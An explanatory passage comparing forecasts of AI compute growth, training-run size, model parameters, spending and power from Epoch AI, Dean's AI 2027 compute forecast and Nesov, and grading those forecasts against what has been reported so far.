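In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI still expected exponential growth to continue through the decade. It named changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds a year to the time needed to build it. Labs could keep increasing the size of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of their total compute, but not indefinitely.

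Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and projects that training runs for frontier models will reach that length around 2027.

The hardware has kept up with the forecast so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and leading labs have increased their own share faster. It is harder to judge whether training runs have kept up. A forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, with fourfold growth a year, implies about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, which is eight times Anthropic's limit for most of its models. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, which estimated what would be feasible rather than what labs would choose to do.

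In *Compute Forecast*, part of the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold. The largest training runs would reach 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10^27 by February 2026 and 2 × 10^28 by March 2027.

Dean estimated model size by comparison with GPT-4: a model trained with a thousand times the compute would need about 32 times as many active parameters, or roughly 10 trillion in early 2027. Nesov gets 7.9 trillion from the same compute, but a year later. Dean's forecast assumes that the leading company will design its own inference chip, rather than deriving the size from planned racks. The chip would have 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, slightly more than an entire GB200 rack. It could hold a 10-trillion-parameter model in FP4 and serve 440 requests at 45 tokens per second.

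Dean's forecasts of spending and power have held up well. Dean expected the leading company to spend about $40 billion on compute in 2026 and use 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, and that OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. Dean was less accurate about the Rubin chip, which reaches 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic rather than the 6 Dean expected.

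The largest training runs seem to be well behind the forecast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest run as a possible exception. AI Futures Project, which published it, gave as its best guess that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it stressed how uncertain this was. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Dean had expected by February 2026.

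Dean also expected the best models to shrink during 2027, from 10 trillion active parameters to 2 trillion by December, as automated research made training more efficient and labs distilled large models into small ones. Nesov's forecast leaves out such advances in algorithms, and its models grow every year.
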